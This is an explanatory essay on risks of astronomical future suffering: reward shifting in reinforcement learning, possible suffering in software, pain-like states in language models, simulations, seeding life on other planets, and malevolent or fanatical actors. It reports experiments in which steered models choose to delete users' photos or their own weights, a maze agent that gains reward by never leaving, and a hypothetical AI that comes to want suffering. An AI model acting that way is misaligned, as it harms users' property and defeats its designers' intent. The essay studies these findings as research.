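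The proposal seems harder to apply to serious injuries. Tomasik quotes the computer scientist Len Schubert, who imagines a robot that learns only from pleasure. If it enjoys caring for an injured leg, it will try to get injured, and if it enjoys having narrowly avoided injury, it will look for danger. Designers could instead make it happier the safer it feels, but then it might neglect an accidental injury. The remaining option is to shift all its feelings upward, so that even the worst is mildly pleasant.

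### Adding a constant to every reward

Reinforcement learning makes this last option precise. A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, where a reward is a number that its designers attach to each outcome. Most such agents give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The value of a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, is then the expected total

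V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose the task never ends and the designers add a constant c to every reward. Every policy's value rises by

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and c = 5, the increase is 5/0.1, or 50. If one policy was worth −30 and another −10, they are now worth 20 and 40. The second is still better by 20, so the best policy hasn't changed. If all the original rewards were between −5 and 0, they are now between 0 and 5, and the agent can do the same task without receiving a negative reward.

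Tomasik showed in 2014 that the result also holds for a simple agent with a fixed lifespan. The result can fail when the agent's actions affect how long the task lasts. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step it takes to leave a maze, and later points count as much as earlier ones. A 3-step route scores −3 and a 10-step route scores −10, so the robot takes the short one. If the designers add 2 to each reward, every step in the maze earns 1 point, the routes score 3 and 10, and the robot does best by never leaving. The designers can fix this by giving the robot 2 points for each step after it leaves. Over 100 steps, the short route then scores 3 + 194 = 197 and the long one scores 10 + 180 = 190.

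The constant can also affect how an agent learns, even when it doesn't change which policy is best. If the agent starts with an estimated value of zero for every action, a first reward of −1 will lead it to try something else, while a first reward of +4 may lead it to repeat the same action forever. Programmers can correct for this by changing the starting estimates.

Negative rewards are mostly a convenience, but removing them may not remove suffering. Tomasik is a functionalist, so he thinks mental states depend on what they do within a system. He thinks that if adding a constant to an agent's rewards leaves its processing and behaviour otherwise the same, its experience stays the same too. Schubert makes a similar point about his robot, which would still yell for help when injured even if its designers had labelled all its feelings positive.

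The sign of a reward is therefore a poor guide to valence. In an example from Tomasik, a severe headache scores −6, a mild one −2, no headache −1 and pleasant music 0. Adding 1,048 to every score makes them all positive, but preserves their order and leaves the headaches just as painful. If programs can suffer at all, they could suffer while receiving only positive rewards, or receive only negative rewards without suffering.

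Tomasik considers several accounts of what distinguishes pain from pleasure, but says he remains very confused. On one account, pain means things aren't good enough and something has to change, while pleasure means they can continue. A simple reinforcement learner always seeks more reward, so it may lack this distinction. A dental patient is a problem for this account, because he is in pain but his best plan is to keep still. Tomasik replies that the patient still wishes the pain would stop, and would end it if he could do so without spoiling the treatment.

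He also suggests that animals have separate brain systems for reward and punishment because this saves energy. Suppose three outcomes worth 4, 5 and 9 are equally common, and the brain uses energy in proportion to the size of each signal. If it measures them all from zero, the three signals use 18 units of energy. If it treats 5 as neutral, the signals become −1, 0 and +4 and use only 5 units, so a mixture of good and bad signals uses the least energy. A computer that stores every reward as a 64-bit number uses the same storage for −1 as for 9. If animals evolved pain as well as pleasure because having both saves energy, that reason may not apply to digital minds.

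### Suffering subroutines and competition

Even if an economy's main workers felt fine, some of the processes inside them might suffer. A suffering subroutine is a part of a larger computation that can itself suffer. In *What are suffering subroutines*, Tomasik describes people as one kind of subroutine, since they turn inputs into outputs in pursuit of goals. He sees only differences of degree between people and simpler programs. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013) gives news reporting and automated stock trading as examples of current systems that might be at least somewhat conscious. Tomasik has also suggested that some existing reinforcement-learning agents may be marginally sentient.

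This view makes suffering subroutines seem likely partly because it requires so little for a process to suffer. A thermostat also takes an input, processes it and pursues a goal. Even if no sharp boundary separates systems that suffer from those that don't, a thermostat could be far from suffering, just as a molehill is far from being a mountain though there is no sharp boundary between hills and mountains either. It is also unclear how to count sufferers, since a trading program with 1,000 parts that each pursue a goal might contain one, 1,000 or none. The Center on Long-Term Risk leaves such questions to future generations.

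Grey and Segerie (2025) say in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that efficient solutions might happen to involve suffering, for example if trillions of artificial minds did computational work in terrible conditions. They don't explain why suffering would be efficient. DiGiovanni thinks much depends on how hard it would be to design digital workers that suffer little or not at all. He considers an s-risk from digital labour unlikely by default if this is very easy, but if it is difficult, some owners might not bother.

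Whether the cost of preventing suffering is one-off or recurring matters as well as its size. Suppose a civilisation runs a trillion copies of a worker, and redesigning it to be painless costs as much as running a million copies for a year. The redesign adds one millionth to a single year's costs. But if the painless version needs 1% more computing power, the added cost every year equals that of running ten billion extra workers. Owners with even slight concern for their workers would probably pay for the redesign, but the recurring cost could put a firm in a competitive market out of business.

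The economist Robin Hanson imagines such competition among emulations, which are software copies of particular human brains. Since owners could freely copy a good worker, wages would fall to about the cost of running an emulation. The workers could still be happy, because owners would copy whoever did the best work at that wage, and those might be people who loved their jobs. But owners might also copy people who worked out of fear, if fear got more done.

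Bostrom describes a different outcome, in which competition favours systems without consciousness because consciousness gives them no advantage. The economy would be highly productive, but nobody would be there to enjoy it. A classical utilitarian would see this as an enormous loss, although it wouldn't be an s-risk. DiGiovanni also cites Bostrom and Carl Shulman, along with Hanson, for the more hopeful argument that digital minds could be more productive than biological ones and easier to design for happiness. Even if designers could build such minds, competition would lead them to do so only if happy minds worked at least as well as the alternatives.

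### Pleasure and pain per joule

The minds in these scenarios exist to do a job, but Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, considers hardware built only to produce feeling. He calls it hedonium if it produces as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, and dolorium if it does the same for pain. By default, he expects hedonium to yield as much pleasure per joule as dolorium yields pain, because the two make similar demands on awareness, memory and decision-making.

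The worst injuries seem to hurt people more than the best pleasures please them. Shulman attributes this imbalance to evolution, because an animal that dies loses all its future offspring, while a single sex act can gain it only a few. Designers who set pleasure or pain to its maximum would have no reason to copy the imbalance. If he is right, even weak benevolence could make the future good by classical utilitarian standards, because it would only need to produce moderately more hedonium (matter optimized for pleasure) than dolorium (matter optimized for suffering).

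A commenter, Gwern, objects that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so painful states may also be easier to produce. Shulman replies that evolution linked pain to injury because this helped animals survive, and that artificial minds needn't have the same link. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* argues that if people mainly seek pleasure to satisfy bothersome needs, there may be nothing better than complete contentment, and so no pleasure as intense as the worst suffering.

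Knutsson argues that Shulman's claim is too vague to assess without a common unit for pleasure and pain. He compares it to asking whether a joule can produce more units of fear or of pride. Counting just-noticeable differences might work for a person with moderate pain, but hardware designed to produce as many of them as possible might not suffer very much. Shulman also leaves out the cost of designing the hardware, and dolorium could be easier to design even if it were no more efficient to run.

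Knutsson's objection seems right, and it applies equally to the claim that pain takes fewer resources to produce. In any case, dolorium has no obvious use in an ordinary economy. Another commenter on Shulman's post expects competition to leave little dolorium or hedonium, since settlers who used their energy on feelings would be outcompeted by those who used it to reproduce. The main exceptions would be agents who want suffering for its own sake or use it as a threat.

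### Pain-like states in language models

Existing AI systems may provide evidence. Experiments in 2025 by Ensign and colleagues and by Tagliabue and Dung found that language models prefer some conversations to others. Later studies have looked for internal states that affect a model's behaviour as pleasure or pain would, whether or not the model feels anything. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) assesses three of these studies.

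In one study, Ren and colleagues asked 56 models to compare pairs of conversations and say which had made them happier or less sad. The conversations were formatted as though the model had taken part in them. The answers were fairly consistent. When models were given a tool for ending a conversation, they used it more in the kinds of conversation they rated badly, though this was much stronger in some models than in others. Williams points out that training could have taught the models to regard certain topics as inappropriate, which would make them both end conversations about those topics and call them sad.

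The second study, by Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, measured 171 emotion concepts inside the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main dimension along which these concepts varied correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. But the model used the same internal patterns for its own apparent emotions as for those of users and fictional characters, so the patterns may represent emotions without the model having them.

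Han and colleagues trained a small model to find rewarded squares in a maze and avoid penalised ones. They then found the internal pattern linked to penalties and strengthened it, a technique called steering. The model expressed more doubt about its reasoning and refused more requests. Williams thinks the pattern may just track how well the model is meeting its goals, as a chess player can know she is losing without feeling bad.

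In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) compared models' internal activity on sentences about pain with their activity on sentences about fear, anger, harmless bodily sensations and other topics. They found a pattern specific to pain in all 25 models they tested. The pattern was stronger when a user insulted or manipulated the model than in neutral conversations, and weaker when the user described their own suffering. This suggests that the pattern could represent the model's own pain. But they measured it just before the model replied, so it might instead represent the pain of whoever speaks next.

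They then steered three models with the pattern and made them choose between two buttons. The table shows how often a medium-sized model, Qwen 2.5 32B, chose the harmful button. The random pattern was equally strong but had no particular meaning.

| Harmful choice and alternative | No steering | Random pattern | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 59% | 75% |
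| Delete its own weights, or do nothing | 5% | 21% | 58% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 10% | 83% |

Deleting a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, would destroy it. Pain had a much larger effect than sadness when the alternative was a harmless action, which suggests that it does more than put the model in a generally negative state. But steering reduced how often the model chose a free button labelled as relieving its pain, from 86% to 56%. When Tagliabue and colleagues asked the steered model which button was better and which was worse, it named the harmful one both times on 52% of prompts, so its choices may not reflect a preference for harm.

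They suggest the pattern could resemble the despair of animals that have learned they can't escape pain. A simpler explanation is that steering disrupts the model's decisions. At half the strength, most choices stayed close to normal, and at one and a half times the strength, they depended on which button came first. Without steering, the model never picked the harmful button in 560 choices made after users had insulted, dismissed or manipulated it.

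Other experiments have found behavior closer to relief-seeking. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) steered models with a more general negative pattern. Tagliabue and colleagues report that those models removed the pattern when they had a tool to do so, and avoided options paired with it. This is better evidence of a state that works like pain, because an animal in pain also acts to end it.

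None of these results shows that a model feels anything. Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing about pain, so steering could make one play a character in pain. The models' own statements are little help because training can change them. Before the button experiment, Qwen 2.5 32B denied having feelings in all eight test replies, but after Tagliabue and colleagues trained it to stop giving automatic denials, it denied them in none. Williams concludes that the evidence doesn't yet establish even functional valence, meaning states that do what pleasure and pain do in animals. Williams also concludes that such states could exist without consciousness.

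The experiments also provide little evidence that pain-like states make a model better at its work. Steering with the pain pattern left the medium-sized model's accuracy on factual questions about the same, at 69%. On simple two-option questions, it reduced the largest model's accuracy from 100% to 76.5%. But adding a state artificially is a poor test of whether it is useful, just as causing someone pain during an exam wouldn't show whether pain is useful. Removing the state would be a better test. Gilg and colleagues ran a similar test on a pattern that tracked which tasks a model preferred. Williams reports that strengthening the pattern could change the model's choices, but removing it left them almost the same.

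*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) argues that developers should study welfare-like states because they could affect behaviour, whatever their moral status. It proposes checking whether different measures agree and whether a state predicts behaviour outside the setting that produced it. For models trained to have a different level of welfare, it recommends checking whether they still differ from the original when both receive the same conversation history. A company would have a commercial reason to remove a pain-like state that led its model to delete customers' photos, but not one that hurt the model without affecting its work. These tests would probably miss a state of the second kind.

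## Suffering in simulations and in wild nature spread to other planets

Evolution has produced animals that feel pain, so a civilisation could create suffering on a vast scale just by copying them. It could simulate people or animals in enough detail that they suffer, or send life to other planets. The suffering would come with whatever the civilisation copied, even if nobody found it useful.

### Reasons to run detailed simulations

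DiGiovanni expects civilisations with difficult, large-scale goals to want accurate forecasts. For instance, a civilisation that wanted to avoid harmful encounters with aliens might simulate the evolution of many kinds of life to learn what sorts of civilisation tend to result. Each simulation could include many generations of animals that starve, fall ill or are killed by predators. DiGiovanni compares such simulations to present-day animal testing.

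Other motives are less practical. Tomasik (2014) imagines nature lovers exploring simulations of Earth's past landscapes, where digital brains make the animals more realistic. Even a virtual living room might have an insect struggling in a spider's web. Game designers might give sophisticated minds to the monsters that players fight. Biologists could study evolution in virtual ecosystems, and some environmentalists might run such worlds with nobody watching because they value nature for its own sake.

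If one run of a simulation reproduced all the animal suffering in Earth's history, a thousand runs would contain a thousand times as much, which should meet the absolute threshold for an s-risk. A civilisation able to do one run could probably do many, since it would only have to write the program once.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for harm that an AI does to minds inside its own computations. An AI might predict how people would react to something by simulating them so closely that the simulations were conscious, then delete them once it had an answer. Unlike most dangers people associate with AI, this harm would happen inside the machine, where its makers might never notice it.

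### When a simulation contains a mind

A computer model of an animal doesn't necessarily feel anything. An ecologist can represent a rabbit population with a single number, and nothing suffers when the model lowers that number from 40,000 to 39,000. At the other extreme, a program might simulate every neuron in the brain of a rabbit being killed by a fox. If having a mind depends only on the pattern of processing, that program would suffer as the rabbit does.

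Bostrom (2016), in *Are you in a computer simulation?*, uses the term "substrate independence" for the assumption that a mind does not require biological matter. On this assumption, a program could contain millions of minds even if it displayed nothing on a screen, while a realistic film of a dying fish could contain none.

Many simulated creatures would be more complex than a single number but simpler than a complete brain. A game monster, for example, might have only a health score and a rule to flee when the score is low. Someone who shares Tomasik's view that very simple programs may be slightly sentient would give the monster some moral weight, but most people would give it none.

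### The simulation argument

Simulated minds are best known from a different debate, about whether people today are living in a simulation. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, argues that at least one of three propositions is true:

1. Humanity will very probably go extinct before it reaches a "posthuman" stage, with technology far beyond today's.
2. Any posthuman civilisation is extremely unlikely to run many simulations of its own evolutionary history.
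3. People today are almost certainly living in a computer simulation.

The argument depends on how many simulated people there would be. Suppose one civilisation in 1,000 reaches the posthuman stage and runs a million simulations of its past, each with as many people as the original. There would then be a million simulated histories for every 1,000 real ones, and 99.9% of people with lives like ours would be simulated. We can avoid this result only if one of the first two propositions is true and there are therefore very few simulations. *The Simulation Argument FAQ* stresses that the argument doesn't show which of the three propositions is true.

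The size of the s-risk depends on how many suffering minds future civilisations will simulate, whether or not people today are simulated. The second proposition would be only partly reassuring, since a civilisation with no interest in simulating its ancestors might still simulate aliens or wildlife. If the third is true, simulations can contain suffering, because people suffer, but that wouldn't show how many more simulations anyone will run.

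### Doubts about simulated suffering

A civilisation that wants a forecast will probably use the simplest model that is accurate enough. Epidemiologists can predict an outbreak without simulating what any patient thinks. If simulating a brain takes a million times as much computing power as using a summary of its behaviour, planners could run a million rough forecasts with the computing power needed for one detailed forecast, and the rough ones would often be more useful. DiGiovanni is surely right that detail improves forecasts in some cases, but this doesn't show that the improvement would justify the extra computing power. Entertainment may need even less detail, because an animal only has to look convincing. The objection is weaker for research into minds, where a rough model might leave out what the researchers want to study.

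Substrate independence could also be false. If so, simulated creatures would feel nothing, however detailed they were, and Bostrom's argument would fail too. This would remove the risk of suffering in simulations, but nobody can currently show that substrate independence is false. A civilisation that wrongly believed it was false would see no reason to be careful about what it simulated.

Even if simulated animals could suffer, the operators might be able to prevent it. In a virtual nature park, they could stop running an animal's brain just before a painful death and animate its body instead, and visitors wouldn't notice. But in a simulation used to study how animals evolve, such changes could spoil the results. DiGiovanni adds that operators might leave the suffering in to save time and effort. Mild concern for the animals would probably be enough to protect them in the park, but perhaps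 not in the study.

### Animals that have many young

Sending wildlife to other planets would reproduce whatever balance of good and bad there is in wild animals' lives. Most wild animals die young, although many people picture them as large, healthy adults. *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia* (Sivula, 2022) reports that a trout lays between 200 and 6,000 eggs in a season and a bullfrog between 6,000 and 20,000. If the population is stable, only about two of a pair's young survive to replace them, and the others die from hunger, disease, predators or other causes.

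Suppose a pair has 1,000 young and 2 survive. If each early death counts as −1, the 998 deaths total −998. The sum is positive only if the two survivors' lives are worth more than +499 each on average.

This assumes all 998 could feel something when they died. If 900 die as eggs or embryos, before they can feel anything, only 98 painful deaths remain, and each survivor's life needs to be worth more than +49. The example also leaves out any pleasure the others felt before they died, and it gives equal weight to suffering and happiness.

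The result also depends on duration and intensity. If −1 stands for one hour of pain, +499 is about 21 days of equally intense pleasure, which a fish that lives for several years might well have. But if each death involves ten hours of pain ten times as intense as an adult's ordinary pleasures, each survivor needs almost 50,000 pleasant hours, or nearly six years, to offset them. High fecundity is a good reason to ask whether suffering predominates in nature, but it can't answer the question by itself.

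### Ng's model and its correction

In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng used an evolutionary model to argue that suffering probably exceeds enjoyment in nature, a claim he called the Buddhist Premise. In his model, enjoyment rewards animals that reproduce and suffering punishes those that fail. Both feelings use up a resource, perhaps energy, and each extra unit produces less feeling than the one before. Evolution makes the difference between success and failure feel as large as it can for a given total amount of that resource.

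If n animals fail for every one that succeeds, an increase in suffering costs n times as much as the same increase in enjoyment, because n animals need it. Evolution therefore spends less on each animal that fails, until

n × E′(C_E) = S′(C_S).

Here E is the enjoyment of a successful animal, S is the suffering of an unsuccessful one, and C_E and C_S are the costs of those feelings. E′ and S′ are the extra enjoyment and suffering that a small increase in cost would produce. A higher failure rate thus means that more animals suffer, but each suffers less. Ng thought the increase in number would always outweigh the decrease in suffering per animal, so total suffering, nS, would exceed E.

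Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, found that this doesn't follow. In their example, feeling grows as cost raised to the power 3/4. This has diminishing returns, as Ng's model requires, but enjoyment exceeds suffering. The table uses the same equation with three different powers, assuming ten failures for each success and counting the suffering of one failure as 1.

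| Feeling grows as cost to the power | Total suffering of ten failures | Enjoyment of one success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 10 | 2.2 | Suffering is about 4.6 times as great |
| 1/2 | 10 | 10 | They are equal |
| 3/4 | 10 | 1,000 | Enjoyment is 100 times as great |

The corrected premise is that suffering exceeds enjoyment if the square of the function relating feeling to cost also has diminishing returns. Groff and Ng know of no evidence on whether it does. They also tried a logarithmic function, which resembles how people perceive many stimuli, and again found that either suffering or enjoyment could predominate. With this function, the balance shifts towards suffering as an animal's total budget for feelings grows, which may mean that animals with more intense experiences fare worse.

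The correction removes one reason for pessimism about nature but gives little reason for optimism. With 499 failures for each success, as in the earlier example, a power of 3/4 implies that a survivor enjoys life about 124 million times as much as each failure suffers, which is hard to believe. The model also counts only suffering for a young animal that has a pleasant week before a heron eats it. Groff (2019) warns in *How Much Do Wild Animals Suffer?* that both versions of the model are probably deeply flawed, partly because real ecosystems keep changing and partly because suffering and enjoyment are hard to define.

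Even if enjoyment slightly exceeded suffering, wildlife on a million planets could still amount to an s-risk.

### Terraforming and directed panspermia

Terraforming means changing a planet so that life from Earth can live there, usually starting with hardy microbes, then adding plants and perhaps animals. Tomasik cites a review that describes the final stage on Mars as distant but not impossible. Settlers would have a practical reason to begin terraforming, because a self-sufficient colony would avoid the enormous expense of bringing supplies from Earth.

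Directed panspermia means deliberately sending microbes to lifeless planets, usually around other stars, so that life can evolve there. Francis Crick and Leslie Orgel proposed in 1973 that aliens might have started life on Earth this way. Sivula describes how humans might do it, using lasers to push light probes to high speed and magnetic or electric sails to slow them down. According to Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar travel, Asher Soryl and Anders Sandberg think a one-kilogram container of freeze-dried bacterial spores would be enough.

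Seeding other planets with life would be much cheaper than sending people, so it might happen before humanity settles other solar systems. But Earth had life for around three billion years before it had animals, and many seeded planets might never develop them. Soryl and Sandberg suggest that genetic modification could make evolution about a thousand times faster. If a project seeded 1,000 planets and one in ten eventually had animals like Earth's for as long as Earth has had them, the project would cause about 100 times as much wild-animal suffering as there has ever been on Earth.

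It is uncertain whether anyone would seed other planets with life. Tomasik thinks a civilisation advanced enough to do so would probably also send self-replicating machines, so he expects most spacefaring life to be digital. DiGiovanni also thinks the incentives to create biological life are fairly weak, but notes that people who value untouched nature wouldn't accept digital minds as a substitute.

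### The case for seeding planets

Michael Mautner, a chemist, has argued for directed panspermia since the 1970s. In *Life-Centered Ethics, and the Human Future in Space*, he proposes maximising the total mass of living things multiplied by how long they exist, measured in kilogram-years. All organisms act as if their purpose were to survive and reproduce, and he thinks people, as living things, share this purpose. Tomasik objects that this confuses two meanings of "purpose", because what evolution has shaped organisms to do doesn't determine what people ought to aim for.

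Sivula's version doesn't depend on that step. Earth will stay habitable for another 1 to 3.5 billion years, while some small stars will shine for trillions. If life has value in itself and is rare in the galaxy, spreading it could do immense good, and a catastrophe that destroyed humanity would end the opportunity. He imagines the last person on Earth, who could save some remnants of life but chooses not to. Many people think she acts wrongly, even though saving them would benefit no human.

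Sivula also considers someone who is unsure whether additional life is always good, good with diminishing returns, or neutral. On all three views, the worst result of seeding planets is wasted money. But none of these views includes the possibility that a life can be bad for the animal living it, and Sivula recognises that this possibility changes the calculation. He concludes that humanity should not seed planets for now, although more research could change this.

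### The case against

O'Brien (2022), in *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation*, argues that the suffering on Earth results from general features of natural selection, so it would probably occur on a seeded planet too. He adds that people who create sentient beings have duties to them. Parents can look after a child, but someone who launches a probe can do nothing for an animal that evolves billions of years later. This second argument applies even if the animals would have more pleasure than pain.

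A common reply is that anyone who opposes creating wild animals should also want to wipe out those on Earth. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, a 2025 manuscript, answers that a person can condemn having a child with the intention of abandoning it without wanting to kill orphans. It also points out that people who wait to spread life can change their minds later, while nobody could remove a biosphere that had spread across a planet. It quotes Sivula's more recent view that it could be reckless to risk creating suffering, which is known to be bad, for something only plausibly good.

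*To seed or not to seed* (Soryl and Sandberg, 2025) proposes a moratorium on seeding other planets with life until people can predict the long-term results. In *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos*, Sandberg says that one of the two leans towards valuing life in itself and the other towards valuing only how living beings feel, though he doesn't say which is which. Their agreement on waiting is therefore more persuasive than it would be if they had the same values.

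Each year of waiting puts about three more galaxies permanently out of reach, because the universe is expanding. According to Centauri Dreams, Soryl and Sandberg put the loss at around a billion potentially habitable planets a year. But if ten million galaxies are within reach, at the low end of the estimate Sotala and Gloor cite, a century's delay would lose 300 of them, or 0.003%. Even someone who badly wants to fill the universe with life could accept that loss in return for a better decision. A moratorium might be hard to enforce, however, since Sandberg expects the probes to become cheap enough for small countries and wealthy individuals.

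Centauri Dreams expresses doubt that worries about suffering would stop anyone determined to spread life to other planets, and several of its readers raise the objection about parenthood that Knutsson's argument also faces. The objection is weaker here, because parents don't usually expect nearly all their children to die in infancy. The discovery of life on other planets might be a more effective deterrent. Sivula worries that microbes from Earth could harm whatever already lives on a target planet, as do Crick and Orgel.

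### Suffering that may already exist elsewhere

Other planets may already have animals that suffer, which is the standard example of a natural s-risk. DiGiovanni cites an estimate that billions of planets in the Milky Way could support life, and notes that the lack of evidence for intelligent aliens doesn't rule out simpler sentient creatures. Such creatures would have no medicine or stored food.

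The case for helping wild animals on other planets is the same as for helping those on Earth, where DiGiovanni gives vaccines and contraception as possible methods. In the example of a pair with 1,000 young, using contraception to reduce the number to 100 would prevent 900 early deaths, and two young could still survive. But interfering could do harm. Removing a predator might let its prey multiply until they starved, and people would understand an alien ecosystem much less well than Earth's. DiGiovanni expects better forecasting to reduce this problem, though some people would still object to disturbing nature.

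Reaching these animals would also require space settlement, which could itself cause s-risks. The astronomer Milan Ćirković points out that if humanity stays on Earth and dies out, wild animals will go on suffering here and elsewhere. That would be a reason to settle space only if settlers could be expected to reduce suffering overall. Suppose they have a 20% chance of ending a tenth of the natural suffering within reach, and a 1% chance of creating ten times as much suffering as already exists there. In expectation, they would prevent 2% of the existing suffering and add new suffering equal to 10% of it. These numbers are invented, and different ones could reverse the result.

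In *Risks of astronomical future suffering*, Tomasik (2023) thinks space colonisation would probably increase total suffering. Because many people want it, he recommends trying to make a spacefaring future better instead of opposing it. DiGiovanni similarly favours making any future civilisations that settle space more willing to help, without making settlement itself more likely. He also suggests that people may care little about wild animals partly because they can't do much for them. If so, concern could grow as technology improves.

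## Agents that want others to suffer

Nobody wants wild animals to suffer, so a civilisation with better technology and a little more concern might prevent their suffering. An agent that wanted others to suffer would use the same technology to cause more suffering. Some people enjoy others' pain, and some believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. An AI system might also come to want others to suffer, through competition, a mistake in its goals or an unexpected effect of its training.

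### The Dark Tetrad

Psychologists who study malevolent people often focus on four overlapping personality traits, which they call the Dark Tetrad. Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate and deceive others for one's own ends. Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's importance and a strong need for admiration. Psychopathy combines callousness, boldness and impulsiveness with a lack of guilt. Sadism is taking pleasure in other people's pain. Only sadism involves wanting the pain itself, whereas a Machiavellian or a psychopath may not mind causing it.

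*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) calls people malevolent if they score very high on at least some of four traits: Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. These traits tend to occur together, and people who have them tend to be less altruistic, humble and honest. Some psychologists therefore propose that a single "Dark Factor" underlies them, much as others use general intelligence to explain why people who do well on one mental test usually do well on another. People have these traits to different degrees. For example, many people enjoy seeing a political opponent embarrassed, but very few would enjoy watching torture. The traits seem fairly stable over a lifetime and partly genetic, and psychopathy has no established treatment.

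Most measures of dark traits use interviews or self-report questionnaires, so a clever manipulator can lie. Asking former colleagues might work better. A total score can also fail to identify the most dangerous people. A common checklist for psychopathy has 20 items in two groups, one covering cruelty, manipulativeness and lack of guilt, the other covering impulsiveness, anger and a lack of realistic goals. Suppose each group were worth 20 points. A cruel but patient person who scored 18 and 2 would have the same total as someone who scored 10 on each, although Althaus and Baumann would worry much more about the first. Many studies of psychopaths also use prisoners, so they leave out those who were never caught.

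### Malevolent leaders

Malevolent people are unlikely to affect the long-term future much unless they gain power, but Althaus and Baumann argue that they often gain it. Narcissists and Machiavellians tend to crave power or fame, and their willingness to deceive people may help them get it. This advantage is probably greatest where there is no rule of law, because someone who won't murder a rival may lose to someone who will. If 1% of people were malevolent and each was ten times as likely as anyone else to become a leader, about 9% of leaders would be malevolent.

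Althaus and Baumann's main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. According to histories they cite, Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims and made their loved ones watch, and Mao enjoyed seeing people tortured. Hitler had the men who plotted to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire and their deaths filmed. His minister Albert Speer said Hitler loved the film and had it shown repeatedly.

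Diagnosing dead dictators from stories like these is unreliable. Speer had good reason after the war to make Hitler look as different from himself as possible. Althaus and Baumann also acknowledge that historians may notice cruelty in leaders who caused disasters and overlook it in leaders who did good. That could create an apparent link between malevolence and atrocity even if there were none. People who met these dictators weren't reliable judges either. Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler for far too long, and Harry Truman thought Stalin would keep his agreements.

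Even if the diagnoses are right, they may not explain the atrocities. Power may make people crueller, in which case dictatorship would have partly caused the traits. Sadism also accounts for only part of the harm. Most of the people who died under Mao starved in the famine caused by the Great Leap Forward, and there is little reason to think he launched it to make them suffer.

Comparing leaders of the same system is more informative. Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but caused far less harm. This suggests that the individual leader matters, although the three also governed under different conditions. Althaus and Baumann think extremist ideologies have probably affected history much more than leaders' personalities. They focus on personality partly because far fewer people work on it.

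### Rule without end

The economist Bryan Caplan wrote in 2008 about stable totalitarianism, in which a regime that controls almost every part of life stays in power indefinitely. Most twentieth-century totalitarian regimes lasted until a leader died or a foreign army invaded. Soviet rule became less brutal after Stalin's death, and invasions removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. But North Korea, founded in 1948, has survived the deaths of two leaders.

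Technology could remove these weak points. Automated surveillance could find dissidents early, and machines could replace the soldiers and police who might otherwise change sides. Althaus and Baumann imagine Hitler or Stalin with an obedient AI and mind uploading, which would copy the ruler's mind onto a computer so that he never had to die. If he ruled the whole world, there would also be no foreign army to overthrow him.

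Small changes in a regime's yearly risk of collapse make a large difference over long periods. If the risk is 2% a year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is about one in 600 million. If the risk falls to 0.01%, the chance is about 90%.

A permanent dictatorship wouldn't necessarily be an s-risk. If it never left Earth, it might have to last for many millions of years to cause enough suffering. If it settled a galaxy, a narcissistic ruler might prefer to fill it with admirers rather than victims. But a cruel regime that settled space could cause suffering on an astronomical scale without ruling everyone. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a 2026 essay by Althaus and colleagues, considers a future in which several powers coexist and fanatics permanently control a small share of the universe. If that share were one per cent of ten million galaxies, they would control 100,000 galaxies.

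### Suffering as deserved punishment

Althaus and colleagues define ideological fanatics as people who are absolutely certain of their beliefs, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means to win. Fanatics needn't enjoy making others suffer, as sadists do. In a shorter note, Althaus explains that they may believe it is morally good to make wrongdoers suffer.

This difference could affect how much suffering each would cause. A sadist might be satisfied with a few victims, or even with a convincing imitation of pain. Someone who thinks wrongdoers deserve to suffer would want their pain to be real even if nobody saw it, and would want every wrongdoer to feel it.

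Althaus and colleagues list 116 atrocities since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people. The ten worst account for 181 million of the 266 million deaths. The researchers consider fanaticism a major cause of eight of those ten, the exceptions being the First World War and the atrocities in King Leopold's Congo. They admit that they aren't historians and that many of their classifications are debatable. Because the list starts in 1800, it also leaves out most of the Atlantic slave trade, which was driven more by profit than by fanaticism.

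They count only intentional killing, so the list can't show whether fanaticism is more dangerous than indifference. They defend this choice by arguing that technology will let people eliminate harms that nobody wants, such as disease, leaving mainly harms that powerful people intend. That seems plausible for harms that affect the powerful themselves. But factory farming grew as technology improved, even though most people who profited from it didn't want to hurt animals.

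Retributivism is the view that it is good in itself for wrongdoers to suffer. Most people seem to accept it to some extent, but want limited punishment for fairly few serious offenders. A fanatic may think that everyone who disagrees with him deserves punishment, and see no reason to end it.

Althaus and colleagues surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries to find out how common such views are. They asked respondents whether, if hell didn't exist, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". They also asked whether there should be a system that makes people who deserve it feel unbearable pain forever, and whether respondents would create one themselves if they could.

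Many people answered inconsistently, so the main results count only respondents who also chose "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity (about 80 million people) deserves this fate. The table shows the range across countries for each question.

| Respondents who met all the conditions and agreed that | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
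|---|---|---|
| We should create hell if it doesn't exist | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| There should be a system of eternal pain | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| They would create such a system themselves | 7–11% | 16–23% |

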